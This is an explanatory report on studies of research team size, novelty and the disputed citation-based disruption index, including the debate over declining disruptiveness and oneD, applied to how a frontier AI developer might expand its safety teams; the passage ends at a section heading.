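# Research team size, novelty and productivity, and what the evidence implies for expanding AI safety teams

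## What do studies of research teams measure, and why do they matter to an AI lab?

Studies of team size measure how the number of people working on a paper, patent or project relates to what they produce. Science funders have long argued about this, and it now matters to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A developer that wants a larger safety team can put more people on each project, keep its projects small and start more of them, or hire support staff, such as engineers who build tools and run experiments for its existing researchers. Each plan might add fifty people, but the evidence bears on each differently. A study that favours small teams is not an argument against hiring, for example, because the developer could use the new staff to form more small teams.

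In this report, "safety team" means the people at a frontier AI developer whose main work is making its models safe or testing whether they are. Some work on training methods intended to make a model follow its instructions and not deceive its users. Others test new models for dangerous abilities before release, study how a model produces its answers internally, or build monitoring to catch misbehaviour in use. Findings about new ideas are most relevant to the open-ended research, where a new idea matters a lot, and less relevant to work closer to engineering or inspection, where thoroughness probably matters more.

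Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, from a field its practitioners call the science of science. The Northwestern Innovation Institute, in *Northwestern's Dashun Wang Receives 2026 Lagrange Prize*, describes it as the study of how discoveries come about, using very large datasets, AI and the methods of complexity science. Most of its data comes from tens of millions of papers and patents, including the names on them and the citations that link each one to earlier work.

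The field's best-known result on teams bears directly on the lab's choice. It is stated in the title of Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the result in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, but Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that it is largely an artefact of measurement. The dispute matters for funding. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". A lab that took this advice would start many small projects.

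### Four meanings of "size"

In studies of research teams, "team size" nearly always means the number of authors on a paper or inventors on a patent. Huang and Xie use this definition but do not present it as the only definition of collaboration. Team size is easy to confuse with group size, headcount and field size. A group is a standing unit, usually with a leader, whose members may write many papers in different combinations. Headcount is the number of people a laboratory or department employs, however it divides them up. Field size is the number of people worldwide who work on the subject.

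Suppose a safety department has 100 people in twenty groups of five, and its papers average four authors. The company could double headcount in three ways. Adding twenty more groups of five would leave group size and the average number of authors unchanged. Doubling the size of every group would probably lengthen author lists. If the company hired 100 support engineers, the effect on author lists would depend on whether it credits engineers as authors. In each case the field would grow by 100 people, unless the company hired them from other safety teams, in which case the field would not grow.

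### What an author list shows and what it misses

Author lists appeal to researchers mostly because almost every paper has one and a computer can count the names. They show who received formal credit, but not who had the idea or how many hours each person worked.

Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University points out in Wang's (2026) Chinese-language article *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* that a young researcher with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to co-sign the paper for strategic reasons, and nobody can tell from the names alone whose idea it was. The paper reporting the detection of gravitational waves is a more extreme case. It had more than 1,000 authors, but James Evans told The Conversation that they were testing a century-old hypothesis from one man, Albert Einstein.

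Author lists often leave out technicians and software engineers, and now they leave out AI systems as well. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) treats the solo paper as work "without credited human coauthors", and uses such papers to probe how far generative AI can substitute for scientific labour. In a one-author paper from 2026, AI might have done work that a junior coauthor would have done ten years earlier. The gap between the author list and the labour behind a paper is probably wider at an AI developer than in most places, because the tools are close to hand.

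Average author counts can also be misleading. *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science* (2014) warns that a few giant teams can shift means dramatically. For example, *The dominance of big teams in China's scientific output* (2020) mentions a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson with over 5,000 authors. Adding that paper to 999 papers with three authors each would raise the average from three to about eight. The share of papers with more than one author is less sensitive to such outliers.

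### How far teams have taken over

*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) is the standard reference on the growth of teams. It covers 19.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and 2.1 million US patents. The paper records begin in 1955 for science and engineering and somewhat later for other areas, and the patent records begin in 1975. The study defines a team as two or more authors on a paper, or two or more inventors on a patent.

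The mean number of authors per paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Expensive equipment cannot be the whole reason, because social scientists, who mostly need none, wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Wuchty and colleagues found that when a science or engineering subfield had twice as many researchers, its teams tended to be only about 2% larger, so the growth of fields explains at most 9% of the growth of teams. Another possible reason is that newcomers have more and more to learn and therefore specialise. The weak link between field size and team size is a useful reminder to an AI lab that a field can grow enormously without its teams growing much.

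They then divided the mean number of citations to team papers by the mean for solo papers. In science and engineering, this ratio rose from 1.7 in 1955 to 2.1 by 2000. Excluding self-citations lowered it by only 5 to 10%. The change was larger among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, a solo author in science or engineering was more likely than a team to write an exceptionally cited paper, but by the late 1990s a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

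The fields differ a good deal. The table gives values from Wuchty and colleagues for the first five years on record and for 1996–2000. The records start in 1955, except for economics (1956) and artificial intelligence (1968).

| Field | Mean authors per paper | Share of papers by teams | Citations, team papers relative to solo papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.02 → 4.39 | 57% → 87% | 2.05 → 3.10 |
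| Physics | 1.72 → 4.05 | 49% → 85% | 1.05 → 1.67 |
| Mathematics | 1.22 → 1.84 | 19% → 57% | 2.54 → 1.67 |
| Economics | 1.10 → 1.71 | 9% → 52% | 1.37 → 1.62 |
| Computer science | 1.32 → 2.39 | 23% → 74% | 0.96 → 1.48 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1.61 → 2.40 | 44% → 78% | 2.02 → 1.21 |

Artificial intelligence stands out because the citation lead of teams shrank there from 100% to about 20%. This result deserves little weight, since it is based on some 36,000 journal articles, the last from 2000, and computer scientists publish much of their important work at conferences. Wu and colleagues also point out this gap in the Web of Science data.

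The trend towards teams has continued since. Papers had an average of 5.4 authors in 2013, according to The Conversation. *Nature*, in *Could small-team science be dying out?* (2026), reported that the share of papers with one or two authors is shrinking rapidly in the Nature Index, which covers a selection of leading journals. The evidence is less consistent on when large teams began to receive more citations than small ones. *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) finds that large teams had only a slight lead between 1970 and 1990, which grew afterwards. But it compares papers by teams of several sizes, while the ratios above compare all teams with solo authors.

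### Impact, novelty, disruption and productivity

A citation count measures a paper's impact, meaning how much later work refers to it. Impact is only one of the things a lab might want to increase.

A paper is novel if it contains an idea, or a combination of ideas, that nobody has published before. *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology* (Lin and Wu, 2023), for instance, counted a paper as novel if a scientific concept appeared in its title for the first time in the data. A paper is disruptive if later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) calls the assumption behind this measure reasonable, although the paper is about a dispute over the measure's validity.

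Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference between impact and disruption with two famous physics papers. Per Bak and his coauthors proposed self-organised criticality, a theory of how some systems drift to a tipping point without anyone tuning them. Davis and colleagues produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted long before, in a gas of sodium atoms. The two papers received similar numbers of citations, but most later authors cited Bak's paper alone, whereas they nearly always cited the Davis paper together with its predecessors. The Davis paper therefore scores high on impact but low on disruption, and the work earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize. A safety team that tested somebody else's idea as decisively would also be doing valuable work, even if its paper scored low on disruption.

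Novelty and disruption can also move in opposite directions. *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (Nautilus, 2026) describes a study of more than 12 million scientists between 1960 and 2020. As they grew older, they made more new combinations of existing ideas, but their work became less disruptive. A kind of team that scores well on novelty therefore may not score well on disruption.

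Productivity, unlike the citation ratios above, divides output by the number of people who produced it. In the 1990s, a two-author paper in science and engineering received 1.74 times the citations of a solo paper, according to Wuchty and colleagues. That is 0.87 of a solo paper's citations per author, so by this crude count the pair had less impact per person despite having more per paper. The count is crude because authors spread their time over several papers at once, and two people who write together may finish more papers in a year than either would alone. A developer with a fixed salary budget still has to care about output per person, and a citation lead per paper does not show that larger teams produce more per person.

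### Cause, self-selection and the size of an effect

Nearly all of these results are correlations, but a lab needs to know what would happen if it expanded a project from four people to eight.

Team size and the result may move together even if neither affects the other, because another factor influences both. This problem is called confounding. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested to The Conversation that one such factor is the stage an idea has reached. An unconventional idea starts with a few people, and if it survives early scrutiny, it attracts money and more scientists. Small teams would then produce disruptive papers because they work at an early stage, and splitting up a large team at a late stage would not make its work more disruptive. Huang and Xie find the opposite pattern, but topic, resources or the way people end up in teams could explain their result too, and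 they say that their design does not estimate the effect of adding an author.

Scientists mostly choose their collaborators, which creates a self-selection problem in studies of teams. A well-known researcher attracts coauthors and would attract citations without them, so teams may be cited more partly because of who joins them.

Author fixed effects are the usual partial remedy. The statistician gives every author a constant of their own:

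score of a paper = author's constant + b × team size + other controls + error

Each author's constant accounts for whatever stays the same about that person, such as talent or reputation, so b depends only on differences among each author's own papers. In an invented example, Ann's papers score 0.03 on disruption with two authors and 0.01 with six, while Ben's score 0.08 with five and 0.06 with nine. Pooling the four papers makes larger teams appear to do better, but comparing each author's own papers shows that both Ann and Ben do worse in the larger team.

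The method can use only authors with at least two papers in the data, and it enters a paper once for each such author. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) applied it to 108,322 papers, which became 403,322 entries for 121,734 authors. A major limitation is that the method does not adjust for differences among an author's own papers. If Ann writes her speculative theory alone and runs her experiments with five colleagues, her constant is the same for both, so the difference between theory and experiment still looks like an effect of team size.

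Researchers also often express effects in a common unit, the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations moves a paper from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Disruption scores are clustered much more tightly than a bell curve. They can range from -1 to 1, but their standard deviation in Leibel and Bornmann's sample is only about 0.014, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations changes the score by 0.0014.

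With this much data, even very small effects are statistically significant, which means only that chance alone could not easily have produced them. Lin and Wu examined about 88 million papers and found a correlation of -0.002 between team size and the introduction of a new concept. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least that strong would occur less than one time in a thousand, yet it accounts for only about four millionths of the variation between papers. The correlation is weak partly because only 0.47% of papers introduce a new concept, so the relative difference between small and large teams could be larger than it suggests. Still, a lab manager who read only that the result was "highly significant" would get the wrong idea of how much team size matters.

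## How can citations show whether a paper disrupts or develops existing ideas?

Most research on whether small teams are more disruptive relies on a single measure, the disruption index (D, also called the CD index). Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed it in 2017, and Wu and colleagues applied it to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. In *Small Teams Think Deep*, Lingfei Wu recalls that his coauthor James Evans liked to talk of new ideas "eclipsing" older ones. The index is meant to measure this using citations.

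### The formula

To score a paper, an analyst gathers every later paper that cites it or any of its references, and sorts them into three groups:

- n_i papers cite the scored paper but none of its references.
- n_j papers cite the scored paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k papers cite at least one of the references but not the scored paper.

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

If the counts are 60, 30 and 110, then D = (60 − 30) / 200 = 0.15. A randomly chosen paper from the 200 later papers has a 30% chance of citing the scored paper without its sources and a 15% chance of citing it with them, and D is the difference between these probabilities. D would be 1 if all 200 cited the paper without its sources, and −1 if all 200 cited it with them.

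The n_k papers appear only in the denominator, so they pull every score towards zero. Including them makes sense because a new paper has not replaced much if most of the field ignores it and goes on citing the old sources. But n_k also depends on things that have nothing to do with the paper. If 200 more papers from another field cite one of its references, n_k rises to 310 and D halves to 0.075, although neither the paper nor anyone's use of it has changed. A single reference to a famous methods paper with 5,000 other citations would push D below 0.01.

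Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, rearrange the formula to separate the two parts:

D = [(n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j)] / (1 + R), where R = n_k / (n_i + n_j)

The part in square brackets depends only on papers that cite the scored work and always lies between −1 and 1, while R has no upper limit. In the example, the change raises R from 1.2 to 3.4 but leaves the bracket at 30/90, or 0.33.

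### Variants

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives. One drops n_k and keeps the bracket. Another, DI5, deals with weak links between papers. The original index, also known as DI1, counts a later paper as developing the scored work if the two share even one reference, which could be a widely cited textbook. DI5 requires at least five shared references and leaves out papers that cite the scored work and only one to four of its sources. Another version, mDI1, gives more weight to highly cited papers.

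The table applies three versions to the example, supposing that 20 of the 30 papers in n_j cite fewer than five of the sources.

| Version | n_k = 110 | n_k = 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Original index (DI1) | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| DI5 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Without n_k | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Petersen and colleagues point out that dropping n_k from the index classes the vast majority of papers as disruptive. The index without n_k also remains sensitive to changes in citation habits, such as authors citing more of their own earlier work, because these raise n_j. DI5 still has n_k in its denominator, so it still roughly halves when n_k triples.

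All these versions assume that a paper builds on the work it cites. Leibel and Bornmann stress that this is often untrue, since some citations are rhetorical, some are critical and many are perfunctory. Without knowing which citations are genuine, nobody can say how much of a score reflects real influence. Missing citations are just as ambiguous. An author may cite a paper but not its sources because the paper made them obsolete, or because the author has never heard of them.

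This seems to matter most in the social sciences. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a reassessment by Jens Newig and thirteen coauthors, who argue that high disruption scores there usually come from old ideas given new names, missing citations and subfields that ignore each other.

### Do recognised breakthroughs score high?

The simplest way to check the index, D, is to score work that experts already regard as important. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, report an average D of 0.131 for Nobel-winning papers, compared with 0.040 for papers in general. For US patents since 1980, the average is 0.270 for 37 landmark inventions and 0.123 for patents overall. So the index tends to give important work higher scores. Part of the Nobel gap may come from age, since prize-winning papers are often old and old papers have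 short reference lists, which raise D as explained below.

Prizes are an awkward test, though, because committees reward more than one kind of contribution. The Bose–Einstein condensate paper scores low on D, yet the work earned a share of a Nobel Prize. An index that gave every prize-winner a high score would fail to distinguish disruption from development. The same problem affects Huang and Xie's test, which used six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel and Turing Award papers and the milestone papers of the *Physical Review* journals. They found that the standard index separated these from ordinary papers less sharply and less consistently than their own index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time. This is good evidence that their index is better at detecting acclaimed work, but weaker evidence that it is better at detecting disruption.

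Review articles offer a different kind of check on the disruption score. A review summarises other people's findings, and later authors will often cite it alongside the papers it covers, so it should score lower than those papers. A higher score would probably mean that authors were citing the review instead of listing the papers, which wouldn't show that the review had disrupted the field.

Comparisons between famous papers can also mislead. In a 2023 paper on remote collaboration, Lin, Frey and Wu contrasted Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA (D = 0.96, in the top 1%) with the 2001 paper on the human genome (D = −0.017, in the bottom 6%). Petersen and colleagues object that the DNA paper cites 6 works and the genome paper 452. The genome paper may well have developed existing ideas, but with that many references it had almost no chance of a high score either way.

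### Missing references and growing reference lists

If the database records no references for a paper, n_j and n_k are both zero, because no later paper can be counted as citing its sources. Then D = n_i / n_i = 1 as soon as one later paper cites it. The paper gets this maximum score whether it listed no references, as with Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum entanglement, or whoever digitised the journal left them out.

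Longer reference lists cause a more gradual problem. They add to n_k, because more references attract more citations from papers that don't cite the scored work. They also move papers from n_i to n_j, because someone who cites the scored work is more likely to cite one of its sources by coincidence if it has sixty sources than if it has six. In the worked example, moving ten papers from n_i to n_j cuts D from 0.15 to 0.05.

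In the 47 million papers that Huang and Xie examined, average D falls steeply as the reference list grows. It turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at around 30, and stays close to zero after that. They found the same pattern after shuffling the citations at random, which removes any information about which papers were disruptive, so the number of references alone can produce it.

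The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen and colleagues. Across science, they put the growth in the length of reference lists at nearly 2% a year and the growth in total citations at about 5%, enough to double the total in less than 14 years. They call this citation inflation and argue that it pushes D towards zero. The number of papers that cite a given work grows roughly with the number of papers published, while the number that cite its sources grows with the number of papers published multiplied by the length of their reference lists. R, the ratio of the second number to the first, therefore grows in line with the length of the lists, and D shrinks as R grows.

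To test the argument, they simulated citation networks that grew at realistic rates for 150 periods. The simulation didn't include any decline in scientists' inventiveness, yet average D fell by about as much as in the real data. In a second set of networks, they stopped reference lists growing at period 108, when each paper cited 34 others, and average D then began to rise. The simulations show that citation inflation is enough to produce a decline, but not how much of the real decline it caused.

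D also depends on the citation window, because the score changes as citations come in. In the 1980s the median paper received only two citations in its first five years, so one more could change the sign of its score. Huang and Xie computed D over windows from 2 to 30 years and found that the average score depended on the window. Five years is a common choice, but a paper published in 2026 would then have no complete score until 2031, so a lab could not use D to judge last year's projects.

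### PNAS and PNAS Plus

In 2011, the journal *PNAS* accidentally created something close to an experiment when it began to offer authors a longer, online-only format, PNAS Plus, alongside its normal print format. The editors handled submissions to both in the same way. Petersen and colleagues compared 18,644 research articles from 2011 to 2015, about one in eight of which were PNAS Plus articles. The two groups had similar numbers of authors and received similar numbers of citations, but the longer articles averaged 57 references and the normal ones 41.

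They analysed the size of D without its sign, because a larger denominator brings positive and negative scores alike closer to zero. The longer articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference lists explained all of the gap. The regression coefficient is −0.0039 for each unit of the logarithm of the reference count. Doubling the number of references therefore brings a score about 0.0027 closer to zero, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations in this sample. (Petersen and colleagues report 0.6, which corresponds to multiplying the references by 2.7.)

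This is probably the cleanest evidence that reference lists affect D among otherwise similar papers from the same years. It is not quite a randomised trial, because authors chose the format themselves, and a study that needs more pages may differ from one that doesn't. The test also ignores the sign of D, so it shows that scores move closer to zero, not that papers change from disruptive to developing.

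### Has science become less disruptive?

The largest dispute over the index concerns change over time. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents in every major field had become steadily less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. They used a five-year window and data on almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The finding reached newspapers, congressional hearings and White House speeches.

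Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the reported decline in disruptiveness largely to papers without recorded references. A bug in the plotting software had removed 972,161 papers with a disruption score of exactly 1 from a published histogram, but the trend calculation still included them. When Holst and colleagues excluded these papers, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

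Papers with the maximum disruption score of 1 make up only 4.3% of the Web of Science sample, but they add 0.043 to the average score, which Park and colleagues put at 0.040. If both figures describe the same sample, these papers account for the entire average, and the rest average about zero. A modest fall in the share of papers scoring 1 would then look like a collapse in disruption.

Holst and colleagues could not see the reference counts in the Web of Science, a commercial database, so they used SciSciNet, an open one. There, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references, and the share of such papers fell over time. They checked 100 of the papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references. They think the decline mostly reflected better record-keeping.

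Macher, Rutzer and Weder raised a similar problem with patents in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023). According to Petersen and colleagues' summary of the later published version, the patent data omit references to patents granted before the dataset begins, so early patents appear to have fewer sources than they had and their disruption scores are too high. Adding the missing references removes much of the decline, and several computing-related fields of technology show rising disruption.

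Park and colleagues respond well to the criticism of their data quality. The proportion of papers without references was almost three times as high in SciSciNet as in their own data, partly because SciSciNet included editorials, obituaries and book reviews. They estimate that 20% of the entries they could match were not research, and that this share fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, Park and colleagues found 48 in the Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The check of 100 papers is therefore weak evidence of errors in the data behind the 2023 study.

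They also reran the critics' regression, which adds a separate term for papers without references. Predicted D for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. For patents, it fell by 0.155. Holst and colleagues had judged their result from a graph and did not discuss the statistically significant decline in their own supplementary table.

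This is a stronger reply than the significance test alone, since almost any effect is significant with 22 million papers. But it doesn't rule out citation inflation. D falls steeply over the first few references and then flattens out, so a regression that adjusts linearly for reference count will probably leave some of the bias. Park and colleagues also excluded papers without references from SciSciNet and report that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points. Petersen and colleagues had already warned that a tiny change in D can greatly change a paper's percentile, because most scores lie very close to zero.

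Petersen and colleagues analyzed 7.8 million articles, with nonlinear adjustments for references and citations, and found no meaningful decline in D between 1995 and 2015. If anything, D rose slightly after the mid-2000s, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the analysis left out papers with fewer than ten references, and it covers only years after the steepest part of the reported fall, so it provides little evidence about what happened between 1945 and 1990.

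*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of trends in disruption, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors. Many of the studies apply the same index to the same few databases, so they can share the same faults. The studies that don't use citations are more informative, because missing references can't affect them. One analysis of the text of US patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others report declines in how often new firms displace old ones, and in the disruptiveness of car models, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, although trends in art are weak evidence about science.

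The inventory also lists exceptions. One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, though another found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. The average can fall without the number of breakthroughs falling. In a study of 41 million papers, the share with a positive D fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

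On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published the critics' comment together with the original authors' reply, almost three years after the critics had submitted their case. In the comment's title, the critics now claim only that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, a weaker claim than in the title of the 2024 preprint. Their university, VUB in Brussels, still says that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, adds that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that the decline remains with the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model, and that more than 100 independent studies have documented it. That count looks too high, since the February inventory of 105 studies lists eight as exceptions.

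Papers without recorded references probably exaggerated the 2023 result, but the evidence from patent texts and firms makes it unlikely that the whole decline is an error. Neither side has conceded, and it is still unsettled how much of the fall in D remains after a proper adjustment for longer reference lists. Differences in reference list length can also distort comparisons between teams. Comparing papers from the same year removes most of the drift over time, but larger teams tend to cite more references than small teams even within a single year.

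## Do small teams disrupt while large teams develop?

The idea that small teams disrupt and large teams develop comes mostly from one study, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They collected more than 65 million works: 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They could compute the disruption index (D) for only 24.2 million articles, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects. Software has no reference lists, so they counted one project as citing another if one of its main programmers had copied the other project's code while working on it.

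In all three datasets, D falls as teams grow. As team size rises from 1 to 50, the average work's D drops by 70 percentiles for articles, 30 for patents and 50 for software. But teams of up to ten wrote 98% of the articles.

Some of these figures look different in Wu and colleagues' 2017 preprint, which covers 50 million works and gives the falls as 70%, 30% and 50%. Those percentages are changes in rank, not proportional falls in the scores themselves. The published figures are the ones to use.

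The contrast is starker among the most disruptive 5% of papers. Solo papers are about six times as likely as ten-author papers to be in this group (8.6% compared with 1.4%). If team size made no difference, both figures would be 5%. Solo papers are therefore 72% more likely than the average paper to be highly disruptive (8.6 divided by 5). The 72% is the article's best-known version of this result, but it appears in a sentence that compares solo authors with teams of five. That comparison applies to citations, where solo authors and teams of five are equally likely to write one of the most cited 5% of papers. Teams of ten are 50% more likely to write one.

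The gap between small and large teams also widens as citations increase. Among highly cited papers, those by small teams are the most disruptive and those by large teams do the most to develop existing ideas.

### Older sources and slower recognition

Solo authors and small teams also seem to draw more often on older and less popular work, while larger teams build on recent, popular work. Wu and colleagues measured the age of each paper's references and how often those references had been cited. About 7.2% of solo papers were among the 5% with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers.

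Small teams' papers also took longer to be recognized. The Sleeping Beauty index measures this delay, and is high when a paper attracts little notice for years and then a burst of citations. On average, the percentile rank of papers by one or two authors on this index was twice that of papers by ten. (The preprint says four times, but that refers to the index itself, not the percentile.) This fits the idea that large teams work on problems many people already care about, so an audience is waiting for their results.

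Many small-team papers are never cited. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of solo papers had no recorded citations, compared with 25% of two-author papers and 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Some of the solo papers are probably editorials or comments, but the difference is large. Both studies exclude uncited papers, so their findings about small teams apply only to papers that were cited at least once. A funder who backs small teams for their disruptive papers should probably also expect more papers that nobody uses.

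### Where the pattern is weaker

Wu and colleagues found that disruption declined with team size in every period they examined and in about 90% of disciplines. They also fitted a separate line for each of 10,907 journals, and 86% of the lines sloped downwards. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the lack of conference papers in the Web of Science. They may be right, but then we can't learn from this study whether small computing teams are more disruptive.

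Self-citation could produce part of the pattern, but it can't be the main explanation, because the decline in D remained after Wu and colleagues removed self-citations. Researchers who cite their own latest paper often cite their earlier ones too, which makes the latest paper look as if it only develops previous work. Larger teams have more people to do this. In the 2019 data, self-citations made up 2.9% of the citations to the average solo paper but about 30% for papers with 50 or more authors.

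The patent result is less secure because its sign depends on who chose the citations. Inventors cite the technology they built on, whereas patent examiners add citations to competing technology. With inventors' citations, D falls as the number of inventors grows, but Wu and colleagues' preprint shows that it rises with examiners' citations. The published study uses only inventors' citations, which is sensible because a competing patent isn't necessarily a source.

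### Controls and citation windows

The first major challenge to the finding about papers came from researchers who were already critical of the disruption index, D. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) points out that the 2019 regressions leave out how many references a paper contains and how many citations it receives. It also objects to the use of percentiles, which make small differences look large.

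Their own regression uses the same 7.8 million articles as their analysis of the trend over time, with a five-year citation window:

D = year term + b₁ ln r + b₂ (ln r)² + b₃ ln c + b₄ (ln c)² + γₖ + error

Here r is the number of references, c is the number of citations, and γₖ is a separate constant for each team size k. The squared terms allow the effects of references and citations to be nonlinear. The separate constants allow adding a tenth author to have a different effect from adding a second.

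With these controls, Petersen and colleagues report that the negative relationship between team size and D is very small and turns positive from eight coauthors upwards. Elsewhere in the article, they describe the relationship as increasing. After they adjusted D for the average and spread of scores in each journal and year, the total effect of team size was 0.09 standard deviations, which they regard as noise and irrelevant to policy. In a companion study of 3 million papers by teams of up to ten, also with a five-year window, D rose with team size.

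Lin and colleagues replied in 2025 that five years is too short, because an early citation count will underestimate small teams if their work takes longer to be recognized. They first reproduced the companion study's positive effect of team size, using papers published in 2015 and followed for five years. When they ran the same regression on older papers, the effect turned negative at about ten years and was also negative for papers followed for 20 and 25 years. The regression with squared terms also showed a positive effect for papers from 2015 after five years and a negative effect for papers from 2000 after 20 years.

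In these comparisons, the papers with longer windows are also older, and science in 1995 differed from science in 2015 in many ways that could affect the result. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over a short and a long window, and the sign changed again. This is their best evidence. They describe the long window as twenty years, but the citations in their other analyses end in 2020, so it was probably closer to fifteen.

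The window can't be the whole explanation, though. The 2019 study found that D fell with team size even with a five-year window, and Huang and Xie found the same pattern in their unadjusted data for every window from 2 to 30 years. The positive effect seems to need both a short window and the controls for references and citations.

It isn't clear that the regression should include these controls. Citations arrive after publication and enter the formula for D, so controlling for them partly controls for the outcome. In effect, the regression compares a large team's paper with a small team's paper that ended up equally cited. References are harder to judge. If large teams cite more papers because more people add to the list, controlling for references removes a distortion. But if they cite more because they build more closely on existing work, the control removes part of the difference that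 D should measure. The data probably contain both kinds of reference, and a regression can't separate them.

### Removing references from large teams' papers

In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued that large teams look less disruptive than they are, because D penalises long reference lists and large teams write papers with longer ones. They tested this with 47 million papers from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. They deleted references at random from the papers of larger teams until every team size had the same spread of reference counts as solo papers. When they recalculated D, it rose with team size at every window from 2 to 30 years.

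The deletion affects only papers written by teams, so the reversal is less decisive than it looks. If the procedure deletes a five-author paper's reference to the earlier study it mainly builds on, later papers that cite both may count as citing the team's paper without its sources, which makes it look more disruptive than it is. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises D mechanically, and they call the exercise a diagnostic, not a causal test. They argue that the direction of the slope is informative even if the level isn't. But raising the scores of teams and not of solo authors could change the direction too.

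Their own supplement also complicates the claim that larger teams cite more. In the 2000s, solo papers had an average of 32.9 references, more than papers by teams of any size from two to nine. Only teams of ten or more had a higher average, at 34.8. In the 1980s, even teams of ten or more cited fewer references than solo authors did (22.3 against 24.7). But solo papers are also more concentrated at very low reference counts, where D is highest. These papers could therefore raise the average D for solo authors a great deal, even though many other solo papers have long reference lists. So Huang and Xie are probably right that reference lists distort the comparison, although not simply because each extra author adds a few references.

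### How oneD works

Their second step was to propose a different measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index, or oneD. It asks the same question as D but about one reference at a time. For a paper and a single reference r:

dᵣ = (papers citing only the paper − papers citing both) / (all papers citing either)

Here, a later work cites "only the paper" if it cites the paper but not r, whatever else it cites. OneD is the average of dᵣ over the paper's references, which Huang and Xie estimate from 30 random draws from the reference list. OneD avoids one of the main complaints about D, that a long reference list adds thousands of extra papers to a single denominator.

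Disruption measured with oneD increases with team size, from an average score of 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. Huang and Xie find an increase in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) returns to the 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues on Bose–Einstein condensation in sodium to show what can go wrong. Shortly before that paper appeared, Anderson and colleagues had produced the first such condensate, in rubidium atoms. Davis and colleagues then produced a sodium condensate that was more than a hundred times larger. The result was important, but it confirmed and extended Anderson's discovery rather than replacing it. The table gives the scores for four of the twelve references that Lin and colleagues could identify.

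| Reference in the Davis paper | Citations to the reference | Score for that reference (dᵣ) |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, first condensate, in rubidium | over 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Bradley and colleagues, parallel work on lithium | over 2,000 | −0.04 |
| Petrich and colleagues, a magnetic trap | about 350 | +0.89 |
| Adams and colleagues, an optical trap | about 150 | +0.96 |

D for the whole paper is −0.55, close to the score for Anderson's paper, because most of the papers in the calculation cite Anderson. OneD is +0.61. It gives Anderson's discovery and a little-known optical trap the same weight, and it can only be that high if most of the other references also raise the average. The paper is therefore strongly developing under D but strongly disruptive under oneD. The result from D makes more sense here, since physicists kept citing Anderson's discovery alongside the paper.

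Huang and Xie also define a version of oneD that weights each reference by its citations, but their published results use the unweighted version. Weighting by the approximate citation counts changes the average of the four scores in the table from about +0.31 to about −0.34. Weighting wouldn't necessarily fix the measure in general, but the unweighted version depends heavily on treating every reference as equally important.

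### Why famous papers score high on oneD

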